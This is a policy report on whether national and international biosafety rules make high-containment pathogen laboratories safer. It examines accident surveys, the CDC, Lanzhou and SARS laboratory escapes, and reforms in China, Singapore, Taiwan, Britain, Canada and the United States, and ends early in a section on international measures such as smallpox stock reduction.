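Of the 34 African countries with at least one BSL-3 laboratory, 32 lack biosafety regulations, legislation or mandatory training. It is unclear whether each of the 32 lacks all three or only some. South Africa is probably one of the two exceptions, since it scored 16 out of 20 for biosafety. Foreign partners helped build some of the African laboratories, which shows that donors can supply a building and technical expertise to a country that has no national system to supervise the laboratory.

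Asia had a similar problem in 2008, when only two of 11 Asian countries with BSL-3 laboratories had general biosafety regulations backed by written laboratory policies. By 2023, seven of the nine Asian countries on the scorecards had a national biosafety law. The two figures cover different countries and are based on different tests, so they do not measure a rate of progress, but they suggest a region can go from few rules to many within 15 years.

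New laws do not supply the people and tools needed to check compliance. *Insights in biosafety and biosecurity 2024/2025* reports that India expanded its BSL-3 laboratories without a standard way to assess their biosafety, biosecurity and staff competence. Researchers there developed an assessment tool after many of the laboratories were already operating.

### The United States lagged too

The United States has more high-containment laboratories than any other country, and its safety manual is a model for others, but it was slow to work out how many laboratories it had. In 2007, Rhodes reported that none of 12 federal agencies was responsible for tracking the total, and concluded that no agency was responsible for judging the combined risk of the expansion either. Each laboratory carries some risk of human error, so the total risk grows with the number of laboratories even if each is as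 careful as before.

The government had partial records. Laboratories that handle "select agents", a list of pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten public health or agriculture, must register with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture. Manuel reports 1,356 registered BSL-3 laboratories at the time, but nobody knew how many were unregistered. The list left out some dangerous pathogens. According to The Scientist's *Congress admits biosafety gaps*, laboratories working with the SARS virus or hantaviruses did not have to report mishaps.

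Peters notes that the number of high-containment laboratories registered with the CDC tripled between 2004 and 2008. In 2009, GAO again reported that no federal agency was responsible for tracking all high-containment laboratories and regulating their biosafety.

Auditors reached the same finding in 2014, after the CDC's accidents with anthrax and bird flu. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reports that the auditors found oversight fragmented and self-policing. Agencies had built laboratories to suit their own missions and budgets, with no government-wide strategy. According to Peters, a 2015 audit still found no agency with comprehensive oversight, eight years after the first warning.

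Despite all this, the United States scored 42 out of 48 in 2023, second only to Canada. It earned 19 of the 20 points for biosafety, missing only the one for a national oversight body. Auditors had been describing this serious gap since 2007, but the scorecard gave every rule equal weight, so the gap lowered the score no more than a missing rule on protective clothing would have.

American oversight of dual-use research has also lagged, and it relies more on funding conditions than on law. The government's policies cover federally funded work, which leaves gaps in the oversight of privately funded laboratories. A newer policy was due to replace them, but an executive order superseded it before it took effect. According to *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, its replacement was still pending as of August 2026.

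## Do rules on paper make laboratories safer?

The direct test would be to compare accident rates, either between countries with strong and weak laws or in one country before and after a law. Calculating a rate requires the number of accidents and the amount of work in which they could have happened, such as the hours staff spent handling pathogens. For most countries, nobody has either figure. Garbuglia and colleagues think the known accidents are probably an undercount, because there is no general duty to report accidents and no penalty for failing to do so.

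### What the accident surveys contain

Researchers have therefore relied on accidents that became public. For *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (2023), Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues searched a medical journal index and three specialist websites for reports in English, Chinese and German. They left out exposures that made nobody ill. The remaining 94 reports described 309 infected people, 51 pathogens and eight deaths. Three people died of meningococcal infection, two of plague, and one each of *Salmonella*, Ebola and BSE, a prion disease of cattle.

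Garbuglia and colleagues count each affected person as an incident, so 109 of their 309 incidents come from a single *Salmonella* outbreak among American students and laboratory staff. The survey lists 16 pathogen escapes separately.

Blacksell and colleagues attributed 69.3 percent of the infections to procedural error, a category that includes poor training, the wrong protective equipment and sniffing a culture dish. It counts suspected mistakes as well as identified ones. The figure also depends heavily on one bacterium, *Salmonella* Typhimurium, which caused 154 of the infections, 150 of them attributed to procedural error. Among the other 155 infections, the share is about 41 percent.

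Even the lower figure can't show how often people ignored rules or whether more rules would have helped, because the category includes both staff who broke a rule and staff whose laboratory had none. The figure also has little to do with high containment, since more than four-fifths of the infections involved risk group 2 pathogens and only three people caught one from risk group 4.

*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), which updates the count to 2024, found 712 infections in 250 reports. Three more years are unlikely to have doubled the total, so much of the increase probably comes from a more thorough search. The update also describes most causes as unknown or under-reported, which is a reason not to rely on the 69.3 percent figure.

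### Why the counts cannot rank countries

The United States, which has the world's second-best biorisk score, had 238 of the 309 infections, or 77 percent. If these counts accurately reflected risk, its laboratories would be by far the most dangerous in the world.

That reading is wrong because published reports miss many infections. Blacksell and colleagues found published reports of 28 infections in all of Europe over nearly 22 years, but a survey cited in *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* found 94 in Belgium alone between 2007 and 2012. Published reports must have missed nearly all of the Belgian cases, and there is no reason to think Belgium is unusual.

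Uneven reporting can even reverse a ranking of countries by safety. Suppose one country has ten accidents and a law that makes all of them public, while another has forty and publishes two. The second country has four times as many accidents but appears five times safer. For the same reason, a new reporting law will usually make a country's record look worse at first.

Seven of the 16 escapes, or 44 percent, were in the United States, which has about 47 percent of the world's BSL-3 laboratories. This rough comparison suggests that the US escape rate per laboratory is about average. It may be better than average if other countries publish a smaller share of their escapes, but 16 cases are too few to tell.

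Canada comes closer to a proper rate because it has a national reporting system. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* reports 322 incidents in which 668 people were exposed and nine became infected, or 1.3 percent of those exposed. The survey of published reports found only three Canadian infections over a period more than three times as long. The 1.3 percent is the chance that an exposure leads to an infection, but calculating how often laboratory work leads to an exposure would also require the number of hours worked.

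The closest thing to an international comparison is a conference poster by Dhawan, Pan-gnum and colleagues (2025), *Modeling the risk of inadvertent laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Among 487 reported incidents, those in middle-income countries had 2.4 times the odds of growing into an outbreak of five or more cases. Weak rules could explain this, but so could underreporting. If small accidents in those countries rarely become public, the reported ones will mostly be large, even if the laboratories are just as safe. The poster also groups countries by income, which is a poor proxy for their laws, and reports low precision and wide margins of error.

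### A risk model that assumes the link

For lack of accident rates, some modellers have used the law itself as a measure of safety. Tieman, Adami Oliboni and Campos (2025), in *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases*, wanted to know where a pandemic that began with a laboratory leak would most likely start, and where it would spread in its first 30 days. They gave each country a leak potential:

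**leak potential = biorisk factor × total area of its BSL-4 and BSL-3+ laboratories**

The biorisk factor comes from the Global BioLabs scorecard. The modellers presumably reversed the score, as they did with another index in the model, because otherwise a country with better laws would get a higher risk score.

If the factor were the number of points a country lacks out of 48, it would be 37 for India, which scored 11, and two for Canada, which scored 46. A square metre of laboratory in India would then count as 18.5 times as dangerous as one in Canada. No accident data support that ratio or any other specific one. More than half of the 48 points are for biosecurity and dual-use research, and many of the measures they cover, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, do little to prevent an accidental leak.

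Tieman and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not capture compliance or enforcement. The score may not much affect their result for day 30, when the United States, India and China have the most infections. They got the same three countries when they modelled natural outbreaks without the score, which suggests that travel explains much of the pattern. But their estimates of where a leak would start depend directly on the score. Those estimates are not evidence that good laws prevent leaks, because the modellers assumed this from the start.

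### Two failures under established rules

Individual accidents can't establish accident rates, but they can show how a rule worked in practice. The CDC had two safety failures in 2014, even though it publishes the national safety manual and helps run the register of laboratories that hold select agents, which include both the anthrax bacterium and H5N1 bird flu. A much larger accident happened in China in 2019, 15 years after the government issued binding laboratory regulations.

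| Failure | Rules in force | Step that failed | Recorded infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC, influenza, January 2014 | Select-agent rules and the CDC's own manual | Keeping H5N1 out of a culture of a milder virus | 0 |
| CDC, anthrax, June 2014 | The same | Killing the bacteria before further work | 0 |
| Lanzhou, *Brucella*, mid-2019 | China's 2004 laboratory regulations, updated 2016–2018 | Disinfecting with a product that still worked | 10,528 |

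Inactivation means killing a pathogen so that people can study it without full containment. If it fails and nobody notices, staff handle live bacteria without any of the protections designed for them. Registration and background checks control who may hold anthrax but do not verify that the contents of a particular tube are dead.

The influenza mistake was different because the staff were working in a BSL-3 laboratory and meant to keep the virus alive. They had the right containment for H5N1 but did not know it had contaminated the other culture, which they sent out under the wrong description.

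The CDC's experience did not prevent a repeat at another institution under the same national law. In spring 2015, less than a year later, the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah was found to have shipped live anthrax. Blacksell and colleagues attribute shipments from Defense Department laboratories to incomplete inactivation, which was also the failure at the CDC.

In Lanzhou, a city in north-western China, a *Brucella* vaccine plant used expired disinfectant. Live bacteria escaped into the air and infected people nearby with brucellosis, a feverish illness that people usually catch from livestock. By the end of November 2020 the city's health commission had recorded 10,528 cases, 34 times the number of infections in the whole 2000–2021 survey, even though the survey counts Lanzhou among the escapes.

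Garbuglia and colleagues place the leak at the Lanzhou Veterinary Research Institute instead. The two accounts can be reconciled if infected people were first identified at the institute. The title of the health commission's bulletin suggests this, since it refers to positive antibody tests there.

The workers in Lanzhou did disinfect, so a checklist that covered only whether they had done so would have shown nothing wrong. Finding the problem required checking the date on the container or testing whether the product still killed bacteria. It is also unclear how far the 2004 regulations applied, because they were for laboratories and this was a factory. If they did not cover the production line, Lanzhou is partly a case of a missing rule. A country can earn full marks for its laboratory law and still have dangerous pathogens in places the law does not cover.

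### The safety record of BSL-4 laboratories

The best safety record available comes from maximum-containment (BSL-4) laboratories. The directors of all the major American BSL-4 laboratories met in 2008 to discuss security. *Potential Impact of a 2-Person Security Rule* (LeDuc, Anderson and colleagues, 2009) described more than 30 years with no clinical infections, no major building failures and no escapes that made neighbours ill.

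The directors were judging their own laboratories while arguing against a new security rule. The absence of infections does not rule out accidents, and one of the papers they cite is about caring for staff after possible exposure to Ebola virus. They were also describing only accidents, but the rule was proposed because of the deliberate anthrax attacks of 2001, in which a laboratory worker had recently come under suspicion.

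A clean record at so few laboratories also doesn't rule out a fair amount of risk. Two American laboratories worked for about 30 years and three more for perhaps 10 to 15, or roughly 100 laboratory-years in total. If each laboratory had a 3 percent chance of an infection each year, the chance of seeing none in 100 laboratory-years would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The record is therefore compatible with up to about three infections per 100 laboratory-years. At that rate, the 51 laboratories working in early 2023 would have one or two infections a year between them.

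Infections have also occurred in maximum-containment (BSL-4) laboratories outside the United States. A scientist at Vector, a maximum-containment centre in Siberia, died in 2004 after pricking herself with a needle contaminated with Ebola virus. Garbuglia and colleagues also trace one of the SARS infections of 2003 to a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan. The other two risk group 4 infections in the 2000–2021 survey, with Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever virus in Türkiye, were not necessarily failures of BSL-4 containment, since a hospital laboratory can receive that virus in a patient's blood sample.

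The United States had no binding law on laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens until 2002, so its BSL-4 laboratories built up most of their good safety record without one. Sealed buildings, small numbers of highly trained staff and strict in-house procedures explain that record more plausibly than national law does. These safeguards are harder to maintain as the number of laboratories grows, so a law may matter more for the fiftieth laboratory than it did for the first two.

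### A death with conflicting explanations

Laboratories can learn from an accident elsewhere only if someone establishes what happened and publishes it. In October 2026 a 28-year-old employee of the Irkutsk Anti-Plague Research Institute in Siberia died, and the authorities isolated about 200 of her contacts. Officials in Irkutsk spoke of a "particularly dangerous infection", while the head of the neighbouring republic of Buryatia confirmed that it was plague, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 200 People Under Observation After Irkutsk Lab Worker Dies From Plague* (2026).

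Pro-government news outlets soon deleted their reports of plague, and the national health watchdog gave the cause of death as pneumonia of unknown origin (Meduza's *A 28-year-old plague researcher died in Russia*, 2026). The regional governor later called it community-acquired pneumonia and said there had been no accident at the institute (Meduza's *Siberian governor announces ‘all-clear’ following death of Russian plague research institute employee*, 2026). "Community-acquired" normally means only that the patient did not catch the illness in hospital, so the term does not rule out infection in a laboratory.

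Unofficial accounts of the lab worker's death included a dropped test tube, a trip to Thailand and a visit to the Mongolian border. The Korea Times' *What do we know about plague institute lab worker's death in Russia?* (2026) found no public evidence for any of them. Young's *Russia says lab worker didn’t die of plague* (2026) found that she had apparently co-authored research on the plague bacterium that year, which was a reason to ask about her work. But plague also occurs naturally in the region, and officials said tests had found no microbes connected with her work.

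On 8 October the authorities announced that they had completed their checks and found no dangerous pathogens in nearly 5,000 samples. They still had not said definitively whether plague could have killed her, and WHO was still asking which tests they had done, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says Checks Following Siberian Plague Lab Death Are Complete* (2026).

She may well not have caught anything at work, but each explanation calls for a different response. If a broken tube infected her, other plague laboratories would have reason to review how they handle live cultures, and perhaps how far they rely on vaccination, since she had been vaccinated. An infection from a flea bite would concern public health officials, and an ordinary pneumonia would require no change in any laboratory. Without the test results, other laboratories can't tell which response is needed, and researchers compiling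 the next survey of accidents won't know whether to count her.

### Checking whether a precaution worked

*Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025* (Dhawan, Lim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,126 incidents, of which 148 became outbreaks of five or more cases and 81 were fatal. Failed inactivation, the same weak step as in the CDC's anthrax failure, multiplied the odds of an outbreak by about 100, according to *Century-long analysis of biosafety incidents identifies strongest predictors of outbreaks, deaths*, a report from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP. The laboratory's biosafety level made little difference by comparison.

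The exact multiple is not very reliable, because a failed inactivation that harms nobody often stays unknown. The study also starts from incidents that had already happened, so it can't show which laboratories have fewer of them, and the kinds of factor listed in its abstract don't include national law. It does suggest that an extra check would be most useful after inactivation, when a laboratory can try to grow a sample of the supposedly dead bacteria before anyone treats the rest as harmless.

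Training does not remove the need for such checks. Most of the nine people infected in Canada had a high level of education, many years of experience or both.

More rules can also make laboratories less safe. The security rule that the BSL-4 directors opposed would have required two people in the laboratory whenever anyone was working there. LeDuc and colleagues accepted this for risky tasks such as handling monkeys, but argued that a second person who was there only to satisfy the rule would add distraction and time pressure, which cause mistakes. They preferred cameras, which let people outside watch and record the work. The directors had an interest in avoiding the cost of extra staff, but their argument is sensible, and it supports monitoring the work rather than adding more requirements.

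It is unclear from the evidence whether national rules reduce accidents. The CDC and Lanzhou cases show that a rule can be in force while the precaution it depends on has stopped working, and that nobody may notice until another laboratory tests the sample or people fall ill. National law probably helps most where it lets inspectors look for such failures and requires laboratories to report them. To measure the benefit, a country would have to start counting exposures and hours of work before a new safety law took effect. If it started only afterwards, the rise in reports could hide a fall in accidents.

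## Which national measures closed the gaps?

Written rules did not prevent the accidents at the CDC or in Lanzhou. In other cases, an accident or attack prompted a government to write binding rules or to change who enforced them. The table compares five such reforms with Canada's, which did not follow any one accident.

| Reform | Trigger | Time until binding rules | What officials could then do | Evidence that practice changed |
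|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2002 | Anthrax letters, 2001 | Under 1 year | Inspect laboratories and withdraw registration | Mixed: regular inspections, but live anthrax shipments as late as 2015 |
| China, 2004 | SARS outbreak, 2004 | 7 months | Stop unapproved work and have the microbes destroyed | Most laboratories had safety systems by 2018, with faults remaining |
| Singapore, 2006 | One SARS infection, 2003 | 2 years 4 months | Search, stop work, close the site | Yearly outside certification, but no accident rates |
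| Taiwan, 2006 | One SARS infection, 2003 | 2 years 3 months | Inspect at any time and demand corrections | Yearly audits found improvement, but an infection followed in 2021 |
| Britain, 2008 | Foot-and-mouth release, 2007 | Rules already existed | Inspect independently of the site's funder | Hard to measure, because releases are rare |
| Canada, 2009 | No single accident | Law in 2009, fully in force in 2015 | Inspect laboratories and withdraw licences | National reporting of exposures |

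### The SARS escapes of 2003 and 2004

Singapore's Environmental Health Institute mainly studied insect-borne diseases such as dengue. During the 2003 SARS outbreak it agreed to grow live SARS virus for researchers developing diagnostic tests, according to the Singapore Government's *ENV/NEA Statement on Report of the Review Panel on New SARS Case*. That August, a doctoral student working there on West Nile virus caught SARS. The Ministry of Health's *The Review Panel On New SARS Case And Biosafety* (2003) reports that an expert panel concluded that SARS virus had contaminated West Nile samples in the laboratory and that staff had used improper procedures.

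*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* describes a laboratory with poor records, missing or faulty equipment and a student with too little BSL-3 training. The institute had learned to grow a dangerous new virus within months but had not improved its training and record-keeping to match. None of the student's 84 known contacts fell ill.

In December 2003 a worker became infected at Taiwan's only BSL-4 laboratory, which was part of a military university. *Audit Report for Laboratories of Biosafety Level 3 and Higher in Taiwan* (Wu, Lee and Wu, 2008) attributes the infection to cleaning mistakes and a leak where a transport chamber joined a safety cabinet. Again, nobody else caught the virus.

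The Beijing escape was worse. Researchers at the National Institute of Virology treated SARS virus with detergents in a BSL-3 laboratory to inactivate it, then used it in an ordinary laboratory that studied diarrhoea viruses. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2006), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, report that nobody had tested whether the method worked or checked each batch. Two researchers fell ill in March and April 2004. One of them infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who passed the virus to five more people. Two colleagues who had been ill in February also had SARS antibodies, bringing the total to 11 cases. Doctors took about four weeks to recognise the first patient's illness as SARS, and officials then quarantined 862 contacts.

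*Epidemiological indicators* attributes all four laboratory infections to a BSL-3 laboratory, but the two researchers who fell ill that spring had not entered one that year. The virus most likely left the laboratory in material that staff believed contained only dead virus. Testing the material for live virus might have prevented this, but better airlocks and filters would not have.

### Three legal responses to SARS

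In each place, the first response was to stop work. Singapore's institute suspended its BSL-3 research, Taiwan told every laboratory studying the SARS virus to stop and disinfect, and Beijing sealed off the virology institute. These governments could act without waiting for new laws partly because the infections happened in public laboratories. A government usually needs a specific legal power to close a private laboratory.

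China was the quickest to legislate. In July 2004 the government punished five senior officials of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention, including its former director (China Daily, 2004). In November the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations that China Daily's *Regulations passed to prevent virus spread* (2004) described as a response to the Beijing infections. The regulations bar laboratories at the two lower biosafety levels from experimenting on highly dangerous pathogens and require laboratories at the upper two to get approval.

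The Chinese State Council's 2004 biosafety regulations for pathogen laboratories (*病原微生物实验室生物安全管理条例*) define laboratory activities as research, teaching, testing, diagnosis and similar work. Vaccine production is not on the list, which supports the suspicion that the Lanzhou factory fell outside the rules.

In 2018 China's State Council revised the penalties for BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories that work on highly dangerous pathogens without approval. Officials can stop the work and make the laboratory destroy the microbes or hand them over. If disease spreads, those responsible can lose their jobs, and they face prosecution if they committed a crime. The revision also requires health and veterinary authorities to compile and exchange figures on how many laboratories there are and where.

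China's Biosecurity Law (2020), which took effect in 2021, extended risk controls beyond pathogen laboratories. It makes institutions responsible for the safety of their own biotechnology research, which the government sorts into high, medium and low risk. This wider coverage matters for dual-use work, in which a modest laboratory can produce a dangerous result.

*Mining and quantitative evaluation of the laboratory biosafety policy in China* counts 137 laboratory biosafety policies between 1988 and 2024, with a marked increase from 2003, but a count of policies doesn't measure compliance. *Biosafety status analysis and risk assessment of laboratories from 2021 to 2023* is more useful. It reports that Chinese laboratories generally had biosafety management systems by 2018. But in 2024 some BSL-3 laboratories in the disease-control network still had incomplete records, non-standard procedures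 and too little money for maintenance.

Singapore took longer, partly because it consulted widely. By April 2005 it had sent a draft bill to 89 institutions, according to the Singapore Ministry of Health's *Public Consultation On The Proposed Biological Agents And Toxins Act* (2005). In *The Biological Agents And Toxins Act Second Reading Speech*, Sadasivan (2005), the minister who introduced the bill, cited the anthrax letters and all three SARS escapes. He also expected more laboratories to start working with dangerous pathogens. The law came into force on 3 January 2006.

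Sadasivan explained that the strictest rules would cover 93 biological agents and five toxins. Laboratories that handle the agents must pass a yearly check by outside certifiers approved by the health ministry. The ministry's director of medical services can stop work, order the destruction of pathogens, close a laboratory and quarantine people who may have been exposed. The penalty for some import lapses is a fine of up to 5,000 Singapore dollars or six months in prison, and for deliberate misuse it rises to a million dollars and life imprisonment. Singapore's *Biological Agents and Toxins Act 2005* (2005) also gives officials powers of entry, search and seizure.

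The Act now also covers inactivated agents, according to the Singapore Ministry of Health's *About BATA*, so it applies to the kind of material behind the Beijing outbreak. Singapore's system has the outside checks that the expert panel asked for in 2003, but a certificate shows only that a laboratory met the requirements when the certifier visited.

### Taiwan's yearly audits

Taiwan has the best evidence of what happened after a reform, because its Centers for Disease Control (Taiwan CDC) inspected the same laboratories repeatedly. The number of working BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories rose from three before 2003 to 16 in 2007, largely because the government paid nine medical centres to build them after the SARS outbreak. Ten of the 13 new laboratories opened before the binding rules took effect in March 2006.

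Taiwan's outside checks on laboratories came before its formal rules, the reverse of the usual order. Laboratories built after 2004 had to pass an inspection before opening, and yearly audits began in 2005. Those ten laboratories would have an exposure gap if we counted only the law.

In 2007, auditors visited 13 laboratories for about three hours each. They checked records, watched staff work and interviewed them. Two laboratories had not fully carried out the yearly tests of air pressure and safety equipment, and four belonged to institutions that had not properly audited their own laboratories. One laboratory chief had, without permission, ordered the destruction of wrongly stored SARS virus. Laboratories had two months to correct faults before the auditors checked again.

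Wu, Lee and Wu concluded that every laboratory had improved each year. They worked for the regulator, so they were partly judging their own success. The laboratories also knew the date of each inspection a month ahead and, from July 2007, received the checklist in advance. This probably made the results look better, although fixing a broken alarm before an inspection still makes a laboratory safer. Two of the operating laboratories belonged to Taiwan CDC itself, but this conflict of interest was reduced when a biosafety association took over the audits in 2007.

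At the end of 2021, a worker in a high-containment laboratory in Taiwan caught COVID-19. *Progress and Refinement of Laboratory Biosafety Management in Taiwan* (Wu, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) found that staff had not followed procedures for protective equipment and that the institution's biosafety committee had not carried out internal audits. Auditors had found the same weakness elsewhere in 2007. Annual inspections can test equipment and records, but what staff do between inspections depends on supervision within the institution. Taiwan CDC responded by speeding up the introduction of biosafety officers to provide that supervision.

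### Pirbright and the regulator's conflict of interest

In Britain, the problem was who enforced the rules. In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out on farms near Pirbright in southern England. Garbuglia and colleagues note that the strain dated from 1967 and no longer circulated in animals, but vaccine makers still used it. A public research institute and the vaccine company Merial both worked with the virus at the same site in Pirbright. Investigators linked the outbreak to a damaged wastewater pipe there. People at the site had worried about the old drains for years, but nobody had paid to replace them.

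Britain already licensed work on dangerous animal pathogens, but the agriculture department both inspected the site and helped to fund the institute, so it might have to pay for any expensive repairs it demanded. Bill Callaghan, a former head of Britain's workplace safety commission, led a review of this arrangement. In December 2007 he recommended that the Health and Safety Executive, a separate regulator, take over inspection, and the government made the change the following year.

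The change removed an obvious reason to put off repairs. It is hard to say whether the change prevented another release, because such releases were also rare before 2007.

An earlier British accident led to a milder reform. In 1978 smallpox virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham and killed someone. The government set up the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens the following year, according to *Global Safety and Health* (2025). The committee shaped British policy on containment, but as an advisory body it relied on others to enforce its recommendations.

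### How the US Select Agent Program works

The Federal Select Agent Program enforces the 2002 law on laboratories that hold listed pathogens. It works in five steps:

1. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture decide which pathogens and toxins are select agents.
2. An institution that wants to possess, use or transfer a listed agent must register with one of the two agencies.
3. Each person who needs access submits a form and two sets of fingerprints to the FBI, which carries out a security risk assessment. Approval lasts three years.
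4. Inspectors visit yearly or as often as needed. They check safety and security, and compare the written inventory with the vials in storage.
5. The agencies can suspend or revoke a registration. Civil fines can reach 250,000 dollars for an individual and 500,000 for an institution, before adjustment for inflation, and some violations are crimes.

*Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes the personnel check, and *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues, 2012) describes the inspections. Together, the steps let the government know who holds the listed agents and where, and deny access to people who fail a background check.

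The programme does not cover unlisted pathogens, and regulators can be slow to list them. The SARS virus, which caused a worldwide emergency in 2003, joined the list only in 2012. That delay added to the exposure gap, even for laboratories that obeyed every rule. A list is also a poor way to regulate dual-use research, because an experiment may turn an unlisted microbe into a dangerous one.

Listing does, however, make it easy for a laboratory to tell whether it must register, and inspectors don't have to argue about how risky a particular experiment is. But it may lead everyone to concentrate on what can be ticked off a checklist. IAPS's *Catching Bugs*, a think-tank study of the programme's lessons for AI, also criticises this weakness.

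The US programme has a conflict of interest similar to the one at Pirbright, because the agencies that run it, the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, also own laboratories that work with listed agents. Having each agency inspect the other's laboratories reduces the problem, but a regulator with no laboratories of its own would remove it. *Insights in biosafety and biosecurity 2024/2025* includes a proposal for a national agency that would bring US biosafety and biosecurity oversight together.

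### Rules attached to research money

A government can also make safety a condition of its research grants. In 1975 scientists met at Asilomar to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for experiments with it the following year. An institution that ignores them can lose its NIH funding, which makes the guidelines effectively compulsory for most US universities.

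The original guidelines covered a technique, genetic modification, so a laboratory growing a naturally dangerous virus without modifying it could fall outside them. In August 2026 NIH proposed a replacement that would cover all biomedical laboratory research with biohazards, including unmodified pathogens. *Request for Comment* (2026) invited responses until 19 October, and the policy would take effect six months after the final version is published.

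The draft would cover everything done at an institution that receives any NIH money, so a university with NIH funding could not avoid the rules by paying for a risky project with a private donation. The rules would not cover a company that receives nothing from NIH, however dangerous its work. NIH recognises this limit and asked for ideas on how to encourage such institutions to comply voluntarily.

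This gap may be growing. Morse, one of the contributors summarised in *Insights*, warns that more dual-use research is taking place outside traditional government funding. *Insights* also reports a survey of 541 US biosafety and biosecurity professionals, in which public institutions reviewed more experiments that fall outside federal dual-use policy than for-profit companies did. Companies may do fewer experiments that need such review, so the difference does not prove they are careless.

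NIH also wants to strengthen institutions' own biosafety committees. Taiwan relied on similar committees, and in 2007 some of their representatives told auditors that members did not understand their duties or lacked relevant expertise. Some biosafety officers held the post in name only. If a funder requires such committees, someone still has to check whether they do their job.

### Canada's law and dual-use research

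Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act regulates the pathogen, so it applies whether the money comes from a government, a charity or investors. With some exceptions, anyone who works with a human pathogen in risk group 2 or above needs a federal licence. The threshold is much lower than that of the US select-agent list, which leaves out many microbes that can make people seriously ill.

Licensing also gives the government a way to oversee dual-use research. An organisation that wants to do research must submit a plan for managing its biosafety and biosecurity risks. It must also notify the authorities before experiments that would make a pathogen more virulent, more transmissible or more resistant to treatment. This duty can apply even if the microbe was not especially dangerous before the experiment.

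This largely explains Canada's unusually high score on dual-use research. US policies tied to funding could not earn the points that the scorecard gave for a national law.

The law also requires laboratories to report exposures, which is why Canada has the national figures that most countries lack. These figures don't prove that the law made laboratories safer, because there is no equally complete count from before it took full effect.

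A law can ensure that risky experiments are reviewed, but the outcome may depend heavily on who reviews them. In another study summarised in *Insights*, 18 experts and 49 students assessed four real projects using a modified US framework for dual-use research. The experts' risk ratings of the same project differed by up to four levels on a five-level scale.

### What the rules cost researchers

Shurtleff and colleagues, who worked at or alongside American BSL-4 laboratories, report that health and behavioural screening of new workers can take two months or more, and background investigations take between three and 24 months. Workers begin supervised training in the BSL-4 laboratory only after these checks, and the training takes many more hours. A graduate student or visiting scientist on a two-year contract could spend much of it waiting for the checks to finish.

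Some argue that the select-agent rules can severely reduce the number of collaborations and the size of projects, including work on vaccines and treatments. But some of the burden has nothing to do with the law, because protective suits slow delicate work and space in BSL-4 laboratories is scarce. The longest background checks are probably those for government security clearances, which go well beyond the FBI assessment that every select-agent laboratory needs. Repealing the select-agent rules would therefore remove only part of the delay.

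Laboratories in Taiwan complained that many BSL-3 laboratories were rarely used but still had to pay for yearly equipment tests, and they asked for longer intervals between tests. The regulator refused, replying that the laboratories ran all year apart from maintenance, and that safety cabinets are the first line of protection for staff and must work at any time. This is a good answer for equipment that can wear out even when nobody is using it, but it would be less convincing for paperwork.

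The regulator did look for savings elsewhere. It planned to schedule its visits on the same day as other hospital inspections, and to replace some on-site audits with document checks at highly rated laboratories. Singapore exempted diagnostic testing of patients' samples from its Act so that the rules would not delay medical care. NIH has similarly promised to cut "red tape" for low-risk research while extending its policy to more pathogens. Matching the burden to the risk seems better than weakening the checks on the most dangerous work.

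### What the stronger reforms had in common

The stronger systems require permission before dangerous work begins, let officials withdraw that permission, and send inspectors to the site. Taiwan's experience suggests that return visits and deadlines for repairs matter more than the first inspection, since auditors were still finding faults in the third year. The Pirbright case also suggests that the inspector should not have to pay to fix the faults it finds.

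Most of these reforms followed an accident or an attack, but not all. The NIH guidelines grew out of scientists' concern about experiments that had not yet hurt anyone. Canada's law followed years of worry about SARS and bioterrorism, and closed a known gap in rules that had covered only imports. In both cases a government acted on a foreseeable risk, but the American guidelines had narrower coverage and the Canadian law took six years to come fully into force.

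Accidents do not always lead to reform either. Even after the CDC's failures in 2014, auditors found that no US agency had comprehensive oversight of high-containment laboratories. Successful reforms are also easier to find than accidents that changed nothing, so this comparison probably overstates how often accidents lead to reform.

Countries have learned unevenly from each other's accidents. Singapore drew on accidents in China and Taiwan, as well as its own, when it wrote its law. But US laboratories made much the same mistake with anthrax a decade after Chinese and WHO investigators had identified untested inactivation as the likely cause of the 2004 Beijing outbreak. The US select-agent rules did not require laboratories to validate their inactivation methods until 2017.

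## Which international measures closed the gaps?

After smallpox disappeared, nearly every laboratory that held the virus gave it up, and international inspectors still visit the two that kept it. Few other pathogens have international controls of this kind. Most other international measures are voluntary. Some have changed daily work, while others consist of yearly forms that many governments never send. The table ranks the main measures by how much they appear to have changed practice.

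| Measure | Reach | Effect on laboratory work |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up smallpox virus | From 76 laboratories to 2 | Removed the danger from nearly all of them |
| Inspecting the two smallpox repositories | Both, though often late | Led to repairs of specific faults |
| Certifying poliovirus facilities | 10 of 70 fully certified by August 2026 | Some change, years behind schedule |
| Training and partnerships | Unknown | Probably large where experienced mentors were available |
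| WHO's biosafety manual | Wide | Common terms, but different precautions for the same virus |
| ISO 35001, a management standard | Limited | Little evidence so far |
| External evaluations | Public reports on 108 countries by 2023 | Mostly identified gaps |
| Biological Weapons Convention declarations | 78 to 92 states a year, 2017–2021 | Little sign of any |

### How 76 smallpox collections became two

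In the mid-1970s smallpox was close to eradication, but laboratories in every region of the world still had the virus in their freezers. Many kept it only to compare with samples from suspected cases. WHO did not know how many such collections existed, so in 1975 it began asking governments. It also wrote to 823 virus laboratories and searched medical journals for papers on the virus. The search eventually identified 76 laboratories, according to *Smallpox stocks do not belong to the United States or Russia* (Hammond, 2011), a campaign brief in favour of destroying the remaining virus.

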